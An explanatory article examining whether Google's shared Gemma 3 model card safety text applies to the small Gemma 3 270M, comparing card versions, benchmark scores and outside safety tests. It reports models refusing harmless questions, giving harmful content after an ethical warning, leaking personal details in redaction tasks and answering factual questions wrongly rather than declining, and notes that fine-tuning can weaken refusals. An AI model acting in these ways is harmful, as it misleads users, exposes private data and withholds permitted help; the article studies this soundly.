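# Google's Model Card for Gemma 3 270M and Its Safety Claims

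## The model and its card

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a machine-learning model to tell users what the model is, how the developer trained and tested it, and which uses suit it and which do not. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format because buyers and users had been finding out about faults too late. Commercial face-recognition systems, for instance, were already in use when researchers showed how often they failed on darker-skinned women. The proposed card would take one or two pages to identify the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, list intended and out-of-scope uses (a part inspired by warning labels on food and toys), and give test results under the conditions in which people would use the model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes model cards more loosely on its index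 page, *Model cards*, as simple, structured overviews of a model's design and evaluation.

Google released Gemma 3 270M, a language model small enough to run on a phone, on 14 August 2025. Rather than giving the model its own card, Google added some figures for it to the card issued in March 2025 for four larger Gemma 3 models. The safety text in that card covers all five sizes together. Whether users can rely on this text for the smallest model depends partly on how similar that model is to the others, and it differs quite a lot from most of them in build, training and test scores.

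Gemma is Google's line of open-weight models. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output), run the model and alter it. The third generation came out on 12 March 2025 in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* presented the family as based on the same research as Gemini 2.0, the company's commercial models at the time. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 3 as ’world’s best single-accelerator model’* (2025) put the launch claim in its headline. That claim relied on a ranking of chatbots by human raters, in which the Gemma 3 model was the 27B.

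### Build and training

*Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, Google's launch post (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025), divides the model's 270 million parameters into 170 million for embeddings and 100 million for transformer blocks. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding table is like a dictionary that holds one row of numbers for each token. The transformer blocks are layers that do most of the processing, combining the rows for a given text and computing which token is likely to come next.

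The table is large because the model has a large vocabulary, which Lacombe and Kenealy put at 256,000 tokens. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the March models, gives 256,000 in one place and 262,000 in another. The higher count seems more exact, since each row has 640 numbers, according to a user's question about the model's configuration file (Hugging Face's *head_dim in config*), and 262,000 × 640 is about 168 million. Google argues that a vocabulary this large gives rare and specialised words their own entries, which should help developers adapt the model to a particular field or language.

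Embeddings take up 63% of the model, against about 30% of the 1B and 5% of the 27B. The 27B is nominally 100 times the size of the 270M, but it is 256 times the size if the embeddings and image encoder are excluded (25.6 billion parameters against 100 million). canyon289, a member of the team that built the small model, conceded on the forum Hacker News that such a large embedding share is "a bit funny" at this size, and explained it by experimental results, adaptability across different inputs and consistency with the rest of the Gemma family.

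The model handles only text. The 4B, 12B and 27B models also accept images, through an encoder with 417 million parameters, more than Gemma 3 270M has in total. Gemma 3 270M's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is 32,000 tokens. That is the same as the 1B model's and a quarter the size of the three larger models'.

For its size, Google trained the model on a great deal of text. In the card Google gives 6 trillion tokens for the 270M, 2 trillion for the 1B and 14 trillion for the 27B. Per parameter:

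- 270M: 6 trillion ÷ 270 million ≈ 22,000 tokens
- 1B: 2 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 2,000 tokens
- 27B: 14 trillion ÷ 27 billion ≈ 520 tokens

The smallest model therefore had about 43 times as much training text per parameter as the largest. This ratio does not measure how much the model retained. A long training run can bring a small model close to the best performance its size permits, but it does not increase the model's capacity, and the scores further down suggest that the model is limited by its capacity.

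Google released two checkpoints (saved states of the model's parameters). The pre-trained (PT) checkpoint has had general training on text. It continues whatever text a user supplies and has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. The instruction-tuned (IT) checkpoint has been trained further to follow instructions and keep to Google's content policies.

Both stages make use of distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". At each position in a training text the teacher assigns a probability to every token that might come next. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google samples 256 of those tokens, favouring the probable ones, sets the rest to zero and rescales the 256 so that they add up to one. Training then adjusts the student so as to reduce the cross-entropy,

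loss = −Σ q(i) · log p(i),

where q(i) is the teacher's rescaled probability for token i, p(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over the sampled tokens. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Ordinary training text supplies only the one word that did come next. The teacher's probabilities also carry information about which other words would have done, and how nearly, so each position has more in it for the student to fit.

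Google turns the PT checkpoint into the IT checkpoint by distilling again, this time from a large instruction-tuned teacher, and then applying reinforcement learning. Reward functions score the model's answers on criteria such as helpfulness, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and avoiding harm, and training shifts the parameters towards higher-scoring answers. Google also removes unsafe examples from the data for this stage. The only safety measure in the PT checkpoint's training is the filtering of its training text. Any tendency the IT checkpoint has to refuse requests comes mostly from the later training, and a user's own fine-tuning can change it again.

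Distillation gives only a weak reason to expect this model to behave like its larger relatives, in safety or in other respects. A student can match its teacher only as far as its capacity allows, and this one has only 100 million transformer parameters. canyon289 also pointed out that the technical report, which describes the method, predates the 270M and does not cover it, and said that the team might publish more later. Google probably followed much the same recipe, but this is an inference from one sentence in a launch post, where Lacombe and Kenealy write that the new model "inherits" the architecture and pre-training of the Gemma 3 collection.

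### Intended uses

Lacombe and Kenealy present the 270M model as a starting point for fine-tuning, or further training on a developer's own examples. They recommend it for high-volume, well-defined jobs: judging a text's sentiment, extracting names and other entities, routing queries to the right system, turning unstructured text into structured data, checking compliance, and some creative writing. A developer could run a "fleet" of such models, each tuned for a single task. The model fits on a phone, so an application can process sensitive information without sending it to a server. The model also uses little power. In Google's internal test on a Pixel 9 Pro, 25 conversations used 0.75% of the battery.

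The post's success story is about a different model, Gemma 3 4B, which Adaptive ML fine-tuned for SK Telecom, a Korean operator, to moderate content in several languages. By Google's account, it beat much larger proprietary models at that task. Lacombe and Kenealy suggest that the 270M lets developers take this approach further. That may be true, but the 4B has roughly 32 times as many parameters, excluding its embeddings and image encoder. The post's example for the 270M itself is a web application that generates bedtime stories.

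The launch post says Google did not design the model for complex conversation, although the IT checkpoint follows general instructions without further training. The post does not discuss safety testing. Launch posts often leave that to the card, so the omission is not damning, but it means readers must rely more on the shared card for safety information. This matters because some of the suggested uses are not trivial. They include compliance checks, tasks involving sensitive personal data, and bedtime stories, which are presumably for children.

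### Scores against chance

The card's most informative figures on the 270M model are its benchmark scores. A multiple-choice score means little without the score expected from random guessing, so the table gives both. All rows except the last are for pretrained (PT) checkpoints, and Google used the same number of worked examples in the prompt within each row.

| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | 270M | 1B | 27B |
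|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with free answers | near 0 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 85.5 |
| ARC-c | Harder school science, multiple choice | about 25 | 29.0 | 38.4 | 70.6 |
| ARC-e | Easier school science, multiple choice | about 25 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation out of four | 25 | 40.9 | 62.3 | 85.6 |
| PIQA | Pick the workable one of two ways to do a household task | 50 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 83.3 |
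| WinoGrande | Decide which of two things a sentence refers to | 50 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| IFEval (IT) | Follow instructions that a program can check | none | 51.2 | 80.2 | 90.4 |

The model scores two points above chance on WinoGrande, which requires working out from context what a sentence is about, and four points above chance on ARC-c. These scores cover 4% and 5% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, compared with 58% and 61% for the 27B. TriviaQA has no options to guess from, so the model's score of 15.4 does reflect stored facts, but the 27B gets more than five times as many questions right. The model does much better on PIQA and easy science questions, so it has learned something about the world, but that knowledge seems to be of little help once a question needs a rarer fact or a second step.

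Instruction tuning barely changed this. The instruction-tuned (IT) checkpoint scores 28.2 on ARC-c and 52.3 on WinoGrande. The card also lists an IT score of 26.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. That score is not directly comparable with the 1B model's 39.1, because Google included worked examples in the prompt for the 270M model but not for the 1B.

The launch post bases its claim of a new level of performance for this size on the IFEval benchmark. A typical item asks for an answer of a certain length or format, and a program checks whether the model complied. Google's reported score of 51.2 would be respectable for so small a model, though well below the 1B's 80.2. But users on the model's Hugging Face discussion page tried to reproduce it and could not. Several got between 20 and 28. One ran a standard open-source test suite and got 37.7, counting instruction by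 instruction under a lenient rule. That user's results on PIQA, WinoGrande and BIG-Bench Hard came within a point of Google's, which makes a generally broken set-up unlikely, though HellaSwag and ARC-c came out about four points lower (ARC-c at 24.5, which is no better than guessing). Google replied that it had passed the report to its engineers. These were informal runs with varying settings, and Google may have used a different prompt or way of counting. Still, all of them scored below Google's figure, and a cautious reader would treat 51.2 as unconfirmed by outsiders.

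The programmer and blogger Simon Willison tried a 241 MB compressed version of the model on the day it came out. In *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, Willison (2025) reports that it could respond to a greeting and answer very basic questions, such as the capital of France. He then asked it about a dozen times to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG code, a test he likes to give new models. The most it drew was a blank square, and one attempt produced a poem whose title mentioned a pelican but whose rider was a cat with big wings. Willison did not count the failures against it, because he thinks no model this small will ever be useful for general purposes and the whole point of this one is fine-tuning. His trial is anecdotal and covers only one compressed copy, but it fits the scores, which also suggest a model that can write fluently and recall simple facts but produces little else that is coherent.

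### Where the card appears and who downloads the model

Most people will find the card on Hugging Face, where developers publish and download models, because Google reproduces it in full on the model's download page. Google also refers readers to it in the Gemma 3 overview on its documentation site, Google AI for Developers. Google DeepMind's index of model cards has a single entry for Gemma 3, updated on 14 August 2025, the day the 270M came out. Some other small Gemma models, such as EmbeddingGemma and FunctionGemma, have separate entries.

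Google has since released a newer open family, Gemma 4. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), its E2B model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. People still use the 270M, however. In August 2026, Hugging Face showed 1,384,558 downloads of the PT checkpoint over the previous month. An automated system that fetches the model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads, so the figure is not a count of users, but it is large for a year-old model of this kind.

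The IT checkpoint appears to be downloaded less often. In March 2026 Google's *Gemma 3 release*, a collection page on Hugging Face, listed 172,000 beside it, apparently monthly downloads. The two counts are five months apart, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, most downloads are of the checkpoint that was never trained to refuse anything, which is also the natural choice for developers who plan to do their own tuning.

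## The card's safety and limitations text, compared with the March version

The safety part of the August card is short and mostly general. On *gemma-3-270m*, Google's download page for the PT checkpoint, it describes how Google tests its models, gives four sentences of results, and lists uses, limitations and risks at greater length. None of this text mentions the 270M by name.

### How Google describes its safety tests

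Google names three categories of test:

- child safety, including sexual abuse and exploitation
- content safety, including harassment, violence and gore, and hate speech
- representational harms, including bias, stereotyping and harmful or inaccurate associations

Google used both text prompts and prompts with images in each category. The card introduces the list of categories with "including", so there may have been others. It does not mention testing whether the models would help someone with weapons or cyberattacks.

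The testing combined structured evaluations (usually fixed prompts with a set method for scoring the answers) with red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers from a model. Several teams inside Google did the red-teaming, each with its own goals and its own measures for human raters. The card does not give the number of prompts, testers or attempts.

Google also describes its assurance evaluations, which people outside the model's development team conduct to inform the release decision. The developers receive the high-level findings but do not see the prompts. If they did, they could train the model to do well on those prompts, perhaps unintentionally, and a good result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves on others. The findings go to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review. Google describes this process in the present tense, as its usual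 procedure, so the wording would be the same whether or not a particular model had gone through it.

The card gives its results in four sentences, all in the past tense. Google reports major improvements over previous Gemma models in all three categories. It ran the tests without safety filters, which are separate software that blocks bad prompts or answers. This is sensible for an open-weight model, because people who download the parameters get no filter unless they add one. Across all model sizes, and for both text and image prompts, Google found "minimal policy violations" and significant improvements on "ungrounded inferences". The card does not define the second term, which usually means conclusions that nothing in the input supports, such as a guess at a stranger's job from a photograph. Google acknowledges that all the prompts were in English.

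These results are hard to use. Google gives no policy violation rate, the share of answers that break its policies, so "minimal" could mean one answer in twenty or one in ten thousand. Google also doesn't say which checkpoint it tested. The same sentences appear in the card for both the PT and the IT checkpoint, which probably behave very differently.

The safety evaluations' restriction to English matters because Google advertises support for more than 140 languages elsewhere in the card. A developer who tunes the 270M for Hindi, for example, will find no safety evidence for that language in the card. The card also has no Hindi capability scores for the 270M, since all of that model's benchmarks are in English.

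### Limitations and risks

Google gives five kinds of limitation:

- Training data: biases and gaps in the data can show up in the answers, and the data's scope determines which subjects a model can handle.
- Context and complexity: models do better with clear prompts and, up to a point, with more context. Open-ended or very complex tasks might be difficult.
- Language: models might miss nuance, sarcasm or figurative speech.
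- Facts: models are not knowledge bases and may produce false or outdated statements.
- Common sense: models might fail to apply it in some situations.

All of this is true, but it would be true of almost any language model.

The risks section begins with general remarks on bias, misuse and transparency, then pairs four risks with mitigations. For the perpetuation of biases, Google encourages continuous monitoring and work on de-biasing. For harmful content, it advises developers to add safeguards that suit their product. For malicious use, it cites "technical limitations", education for developers and users, a way to report misuse, and its Prohibited Use Policy. For privacy, it says it filtered the training data and encourages developers to follow privacy regulations.

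Developers are responsible for most of this work, while Google mainly contributes the policy, the guidance and the filtering. According to the card, the filtering removed child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation, automatically removed certain personal information, and screened the rest for quality and safety. It is probably the safety measure that carries over most easily to a new model size, because it acts on the data before any model trains on it. But the card does not specify whether the 270M's 6 trillion tokens came from the same filtered pool as the other models' data.

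### What changed between March and August

Google's pages still hold both versions of the card. Google's *gemma-3-1b-it*, in a copy from 3 June 2026, has the March text and doesn't mention the 270M. The same is true of *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, the page for a compressed 27B, in a copy from 22 August 2026. A user's repost of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* helps check whether those pages preserve the original wording. A search index has listed the repost since 27 March 2025, about two weeks after the launch, and a copy of it from 14 November 2025 has the same safety text.

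The August version appears on the 270M's PT page, in a copy dated 22 August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* was also on the LiteRT community's page for the IT checkpoint on 25 August 2026. LiteRT is Google's software for running models on phones and other devices.

| Part of the card | March version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Token counts for four sizes | Adds 6 trillion tokens for the 270M and a cutoff date of August 2024 |
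| Input length | 128K tokens for the three largest sizes, 32K for the 1B | Adds 32K for the 270M |
| Image input | No mention of which sizes accept images | On Google's page, only the 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Output length | 8,192 tokens | Up to the full context window, less the prompt |
| Benchmarks | PT scores for four sizes | Adds 13 scores for the 270M, and IT scores for the other four |
| Safety tests and results | Text described above | Same wording |
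| Uses and limitations | Text described above | Same wording |
| Risks and benefits | Text described above | Same wording |

Google probably did not change the safety text between the model's release and the two copies of the August version, which date from a year later. Google DeepMind gives 14 August 2025 as the date of the card's last update. The wording in the 2026 copies also matches that of March 2025, so Google would have had to change the text and then change it back.

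AIKosh's *Gemma 3-270M* (2025), an entry on the Indian government's model portal last updated on 15 September 2025, gives limited evidence of what the card contained soon after the release. It reproduces only the card's opening description, not the safety text, but its tags include the papers behind the benchmarks IFEval and LiveCodeBench, which Google cites in the August version but not in the March one. The new benchmark tables were therefore probably in place within about a month of the release.

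In the August revision, Google added a column for the new model and instruction-tuned results on 26 benchmarks for the four older sizes. It also corrected the output length and, on its own page, limited image input to the models that accept images. (The LiteRT copy lacks that limit.) Whoever added the limit evidently knew that the smaller models cannot take images. The wording of the safety section, which directly follows the benchmark tables, did not change.

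### Sentences that do not fit the 270M

The clearest mismatch concerns images. Google reports minimal violations for "both text-to-text and image-to-text", but the 270M accepts only text, so no image-to-text result can apply to it. The March version had the same problem, because the 1B is also text-only. Google probably meant that it tested each size on the kinds of input that size accepts, in which case the sentence is imprecise rather than false.

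The rest of the card is loose in the same way, though. Google lists extracting data from images among the suggested uses and discusses ethical concerns about "vision-language models" specifically. It opens the card by describing Gemma 3 models as accepting images and having a 128K context window, neither of which is true of the 270M. Some readers have evidently taken these descriptions literally. Featherless AI's *Gemma 3 270M*, a vendor's page, describes the model as handling both text and images.

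"All model sizes" is a more serious problem because it bears on whether Google tested this model. The phrase covered four sizes in March and has covered five since August, though Google didn't change the wording or add a result. Taken literally, it now means that Google tested the 270M and found few violations. But the sentence could equally have been written about the original four models and never revisited. By contrast, Google had to add the 270M by name to the paragraph on training data, so a reader can be sure that someone considered that model when editing it.

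The card also reports an improvement over "previous Gemma models". The smallest general-purpose models in the first two Gemma generations had at least two billion parameters, so the 270M has no predecessor of similar size. Google might have compared it with one of those models, or compared the new family as a whole with the old one. Either way, a much smaller model may break fewer policies simply because it writes fewer coherent answers, which would not show that its safety training had improved.

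In the risks section, Google writes that the models underwent careful scrutiny for bias, with evaluations "reported in this card". But the card reports safety results in only four sentences, with no bias score or other safety figure for any of the five sizes. Its benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, coding, languages and image understanding. Google also claims at the end that the models outperform other open models of comparable size on these benchmarks, but the card includes no other developer's scores.

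The suggested uses fit poorly too. They include chatbots, virtual assistants and "knowledge exploration", by which Google means summarising large bodies of text and answering questions on specific topics. The card omits Lacombe and Kenealy's advice to use the 270M only for narrow tasks, though press coverage such as The Decoder's *Google unveils Gemma 3 270M, its most compact model* repeated it. The card also doesn't recommend fine-tuning the model before use, and mentions fine-tuning only as one of the stages at which to reduce bias. Someone who read the card but not the launch post could reasonably conclude that the 270M would work as a small general assistant.

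The warning about factual errors, by contrast, applies to every size, but its wording is the same for a model that misses about 85% of the questions on the TriviaQA benchmark as for one that misses about 15%. Even the 27B does badly on some tests of factual recall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Google reports a score of 10.0 for the 27B and 2.2 for the 1B, and gives no score for the 270M. So "may generate incorrect or outdated factual statements" is mild for the whole family. On all but the easiest questions, the 270M is more likely to answer wrongly than correctly, and a developer choosing between sizes would not learn that from the warning.

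### A partly revised version

Google fixed several of the mismatches when it later adapted this text for the *FunctionGemma model card*, last updated on 16 April 2026. FunctionGemma is a text-only model built on Gemma 3 270M, and the same size, that turns requests such as "Turn on the flashlight" into commands a phone can carry out. In the uses and risks, Google replaced "vision-language models" with "large language models" and dropped the extraction of data from images. It also removed "across all model sizes" and the reference to image-to-text from the results, cut the claim of superiority over comparable models, and added that the model is not for direct dialogue.

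The revision is incomplete, however. Google still describes tests with image prompts in all three safety categories, although this model cannot accept images. The risks section still refers to evaluations "reported in this card", but the card still gives no safety figures. Chatbots remain on the list of uses, a few lines below the statement that the model is not for dialogue. Google also removed the paragraph on assurance evaluations without explanation. It may not have run an assurance evaluation for this model, or an editor may have shortened the text.

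FunctionGemma's card shows that Google is willing to tailor the safety text to a single small model, though the card came later and so cannot show what Google did in August 2025. Google also left in a sentence about testing that could not have described tests of FunctionGemma. That makes it harder to treat an unchanged sentence in the August card as a new statement about the 270M.

### Carried over, but perhaps still tested

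Google almost certainly carried the safety text over from March. The wording is identical in every copy, including claims about images that don't apply to either of the two smallest models.

The card's wording doesn't show whether Google tested the 270M for safety. Google may have tested the model, found few violations and left the sentence alone because it was still true. It may have relied on its results for the larger models, or nobody may have looked at the section at all. The text would be the same in each case. Google added 13 capability scores for the 270M and no safety score, but this is weak evidence that it did no safety testing, because the card had no safety scores for the other four sizes either. Until there is evidence from outside the card, "minimal policy violations" is best read as Google's description of the Gemma 3 family, not as a measurement of the 270M.

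## Safety tests by Google and by outside researchers

The card refers readers to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* for details of Google's safety testing, but that report covers only the four model sizes released in March. At most, it gives a reason to expect the 270M to be safe, and that reason is much stronger for some harms than for others.

### Google's tests of the larger models

Google's main safety test measures the policy violation rate. Google gave the models a large number of synthetic adversarial queries, meaning artificial requests written to provoke bad answers, and human raters decided whether each answer broke its policies. The policies cover six areas:

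- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- personal information whose disclosure could cause harm
- hate speech and harassment
- dangerous or malicious content
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

Google calls the resulting rate "significantly low" but doesn't give the rate, the number of queries, or separate results for each model size. The report doesn't supply the figures missing from the card.

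The card claims improvements on representational harms, but the report's list of policies doesn't include such harms. Google may have tested for bias separately, though the report doesn't describe how.

The second test measured knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google used multiple-choice questions from an internal set and others on chemical hazards from outside researchers. It concluded that the models knew little about these subjects, again without giving scores. In its launch post for the family, Google says it added tests on harmful substances because the new models were better at science and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model could guide someone through a practical task. Still, a model that can't recognise the right answer among several probably can't produce it unaided, so a low score is fairly reassuring.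 The card doesn't mention this test, although its result is probably the one that applies best to the 270M.

Google ran these assurance evaluations on instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the results don't describe any pretrained checkpoint, even at the four sizes in the report. However, the card for the pretrained 270M checkpoint includes the same safety text.

The report also covers memorisation, which is a privacy risk because a model might reproduce personal or copyrighted text from its training data. Google sampled passages from that data, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. It counted a passage as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if the two texts differed by no more than 10% in edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other). The memorisation rate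 is the share of attempts that produced a match.

The Gemma 3 models memorised much less text than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The 4B, 12B and 27B models memorised at nearly the same rate, and the 1B model at a lower rate. Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test for exact matches alone would have missed most of the memorisation. Google also ran the memorised passages through software that detects personal information, and found none. This is a strong result because the software tends to flag text that isn't personal information.

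The 270M probably memorises less than the 1B, since it has far fewer parameters to store text. However, Google trained it on three times as many tokens. If Google repeated some passages to reach that total, the model could have memorised those more thoroughly. This seems a modest worry, but Google's results don't rule it out.

### The larger-to-smaller heuristic

In the report, Google's rule for deciding how much to test is that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". In the launch post, Google says more cautiously that such testing often informs its assessment of less capable models.

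Google had already used this rule for Gemma 3 as a whole, citing it as the reason for running a "streamlined" set of evaluations and reserving in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. The report doesn't name the more capable models, but they presumably include Gemini. So any conclusions about the 270M drawn from even the 27B would rest on a lighter set of tests, which Google chose partly because of work on other models.

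The rule might explain why the card's safety text stayed the same in August 2025, although Google doesn't say in the card that it applied the rule to the 270M. Whether it would have been right to do so depends on the harm in question. For harmful requests, a rough way to see this is to split the rate of harmful answers in two:

harmful answers = share of harmful requests the model goes along with × share of those answers good enough to do harm

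The second factor will usually be lower in a less capable model. The first factor depends on how the developer trained the model to refuse and how well that training worked, and it could be higher or lower in a smaller model.

Even if the 270M agreed to every request for help with a weapon, it would be very unlikely to give a usable answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the 27B scored 42.4 and the 1B scored 19.2, below the 25 expected from guessing. The 270M scores close to chance on much easier science questions. This argument also applies to the PT checkpoint, because it doesn't depend on the model refusing requests.

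Other harms, such as writing a racist insult or encouraging someone to hurt themselves, require only basic fluency, which the 270M has. It can probably produce such text nearly as well as a larger model, so the risk depends almost entirely on whether it refuses. A test of the 27B gives only indirect evidence of whether the 270M will refuse.

The rule is even less reliable for bias. A more capable model may have absorbed more stereotypes from its training data, but a less capable one may rely more on crude associations because it uses context poorly, and either effect could be larger. For factual errors the rule is reversed, since a less capable model makes more of them.

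### Harmful answers in outside tests

None of the outside tests below includes the 270M. The most useful is *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), because it covers all four of the March sizes. It tests 24 models on newly generated prompts, since models may have seen older public tests during training. The safety part has 1,768 harmful requests. Nearly half draw on documented AI incidents, and the rest are variants that keep the same harmful intent. A separate language model judged whether each answer was safe. To check the prompts, two people labelled a sample of 200, and both agreed with the benchmark's label in 93.5% of cases.

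The benchmark also has parts on harmless questions, factual questions and personal data. In this table, lower figures are better in every row.

| Result in *SSP-Bench* (%) | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 53.6 | 25.8 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
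| Personal details disclosed | 70.2 | 76.1 | 62.5 | 74.6 |

The first row supports Google's rule. The 27B gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as the 1B, so a developer would have been right to assume that the 1B was no worse. The difference between the 12B and the 27B is small enough to be chance. A set of older, fixed safety tests ranks the four models in almost the same order, but the scores range only from 93.3% safe for the 1B to 92.2% for the 27B.

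The reason for the 1B's better result is less clear. Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the larger model often began with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. They give two examples in which the 27B's answer was unsafe and the 1B's was safe. The first request was for help manipulating a colleague, and the 1B refused. The second was for help wording posts on an eating disorder so that moderators would leave them up. The 1B did help with that one, but its advice was too general to get around any moderation. That answer may have been safe because the model could not give more specific advice.

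The 1B model also refused harmless questions more often than the larger models in its family, which suggests that it is somewhat more likely to refuse in general. Its lower unsafe rate is therefore probably due partly to refusals and partly to limited ability. The distinction matters because further training can remove refusals more easily than it can add missing ability.

In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) considered whether an earlier-generation 2B Gemma was safe because it refused harmful requests or because it was unable to fulfil them. They mainly credited refusal, which they put at 62.9% to 92.4% of its answers, depending on the conditions. However, they counted any answer with the lowest harm score as a refusal, so these figures may include answers that were merely useless. Gemma 3 270M is much smaller, so inability probably accounts for more of whatever safety it has.

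The *SSP-Bench* figures are also inconsistent. In the main results, 85.5% of the 27B's answers are safe. In an appendix that compares two judges, the same model scores 13.5% under what is supposedly the same judge and 75.5% under the second. Deniz and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The 1B isn't in that comparison, so readers can't tell whether it would still score higher.

The percentages for individual harm categories also imply that the Gemma 3 models were given a different mix of prompts from the other models. They seem to have had about 118 prompts on cyber threats, for example, where the others had 151. All four Gemma 3 sizes appear to share one set, so comparisons among them are more reliable than comparisons with other families. Finally, the benchmark favours prompts on which models disagree, which helps to rank models but means that 6.2% doesn't estimate how often the 1B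 would misbehave in ordinary use.

These results are moderate evidence that smaller Gemma 3 models give fewer harmful answers, and weak evidence about how many they give. Extending the trend to the 270M is less certain, because the 1B has about seven times as many parameters outside its embeddings, a wider gap than between any two neighbouring sizes in the test. The 1B was also the only one of the four models to give an unsafe answer in the toxic content category. That appears to be a single answer out of 24, so it proves nothing, but toxic content is one of the harms that a model's low ability does least to prevent.

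### Comparisons between generations

Google also claims in the card that Gemma 3 is safer than earlier Gemma models, and it makes a similar claim for the next generation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) says that Gemma 4 is significantly safer than Gemma 3 without many unjustified refusals. It also reports minimal policy violations for text and image prompts "across all model sizes", in almost the same words as the Gemma 3 card and again without a rate. The smallest Gemma 4 model has 2.3 billion effective parameters, or about 5 billion with all its embeddings, so these results provide little evidence about the safety of a 270M model. But the repetition suggests that Google uses this sentence as standard wording, which is another reason not to read much into it in the August card.

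Outside evidence on these claims is mixed. *SSP-Bench* reports that Gemma 4 31B is less safe than Gemma 3 27B in its main results (80.0% of answers safe against 85.5%) but far safer in its appendix on judges (65.3% against 13.5%), so it doesn't establish which generation is safer. A June 2026 comparison of Gemma generations found Gemma 3 less safe than Gemma 2, contrary to the model card, though its two judges agreed only weakly on which answers were harmful.

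### Factual errors and personal data

The results on factual questions are much clearer. Deniz and colleagues asked 1,281 questions with short answers taken from Wikipedia and counted "I don't know" as acceptable. The 1B model answered 53.6% of them wrongly, compared with 14.4% for the 27B model. Yet it declined to answer only 1.2% of the time, hardly more often than the 27B model (0.8%).

Supplying the facts doesn't fully solve the problem. FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's answer sticks to a document that the user provides. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives scores of 36.4 for the 1B, 70.1 for the 4B, 75.8 for the 12B and 74.9 for the 27B. The 1B scores far below the 4B, and the 270M would probably do even worse unless a developer tuned it for the task. Staying faithful to a document matters more for the 270M's intended uses than trivia does, since several of them involve working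 from a supplied text.

Model size makes no consistent difference to how often the models leak personal data. Deniz and colleagues inserted invented names, addresses and other details into medical and legal documents, then gave the models tasks such as summarising, paraphrasing or redacting the documents. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained any detail the model was supposed to protect. The overall leak rate is hard to interpret, because a user who asks for a summary of a patient's record may well want the patient's name in it.

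A leak in a redaction task is plainly a failure. The 1B model leaked details in 91.5% of these tasks, the 4B in 46.5%, the 12B in 23.3% and the 27B in 71.4%. A developer who tested only the 12B would have learned almost nothing about the 1B, and one who tested only the 27B would have underestimated the 1B's leak rate by about 20 percentage points. Running the 270M on a user's own device removes one privacy risk, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising what to leave out.

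### Answers to children

Google's child-safety tests concern harms such as sexual abuse and exploitation, so a model could pass them and still answer children badly. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested how well models answer children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions on subjects such as bullying, health and online privacy, based on what parents and teachers had described in public discussions. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria that included harmful content, suitability for the age group, emotional support and sensible boundaries.

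Gemma 3 4B scored lowest of 13 models, at 2.74, when the question gave no sign that a child was asking. The best model scored only 3.31. Size doesn't explain the 4B's low rank, since a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored higher. Across the 13 models, 88.0% of responses were written at the wrong level for a child, and 79.6% lacked adequate safeguards, such as advice to talk to a trusted adult. Most of the failures were of these kinds rather than shocking content.

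Stating the child's age in the instructions raised every model's score above 3.8. Developers can easily do this with the larger Gemma models, but it may help the 270M less because that model follows instructions less reliably. Google's example of an application for the 270M is a bedtime story generator.

Arif and colleagues also ran the questions in Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Across the models, scores in Urdu were significantly lower than in the other three languages, while scores in Hindi were about the same as in English. Because the pattern varied so much between models, they concluded that a good score in English doesn't reliably predict a good score in other languages. Google's results cover only English, so they don't show whether its models perform as well in other languages, even for the sizes it is known to have tested.

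## Fine-tuned models and copied cards

Google released the 270M for developers to fine-tune, so many of the copies in use will have different parameters from the ones Google published. Some statements in the card still apply to these copies, such as Google's account of how it filtered the original training data. But a statement about behaviour, such as "minimal policy violations", applies at most to the model as Google released it.

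### How fine-tuning can weaken refusals

In a language model, the same parameters produce both answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. Google's instruction tuning adjusted those parameters so that a refusal became the likely continuation of a harmful request.

Fine-tuning adjusts them again. The developer supplies pairs of an input x and a desired answer y, and the training software measures how improbable the model found each token of the answer:

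loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

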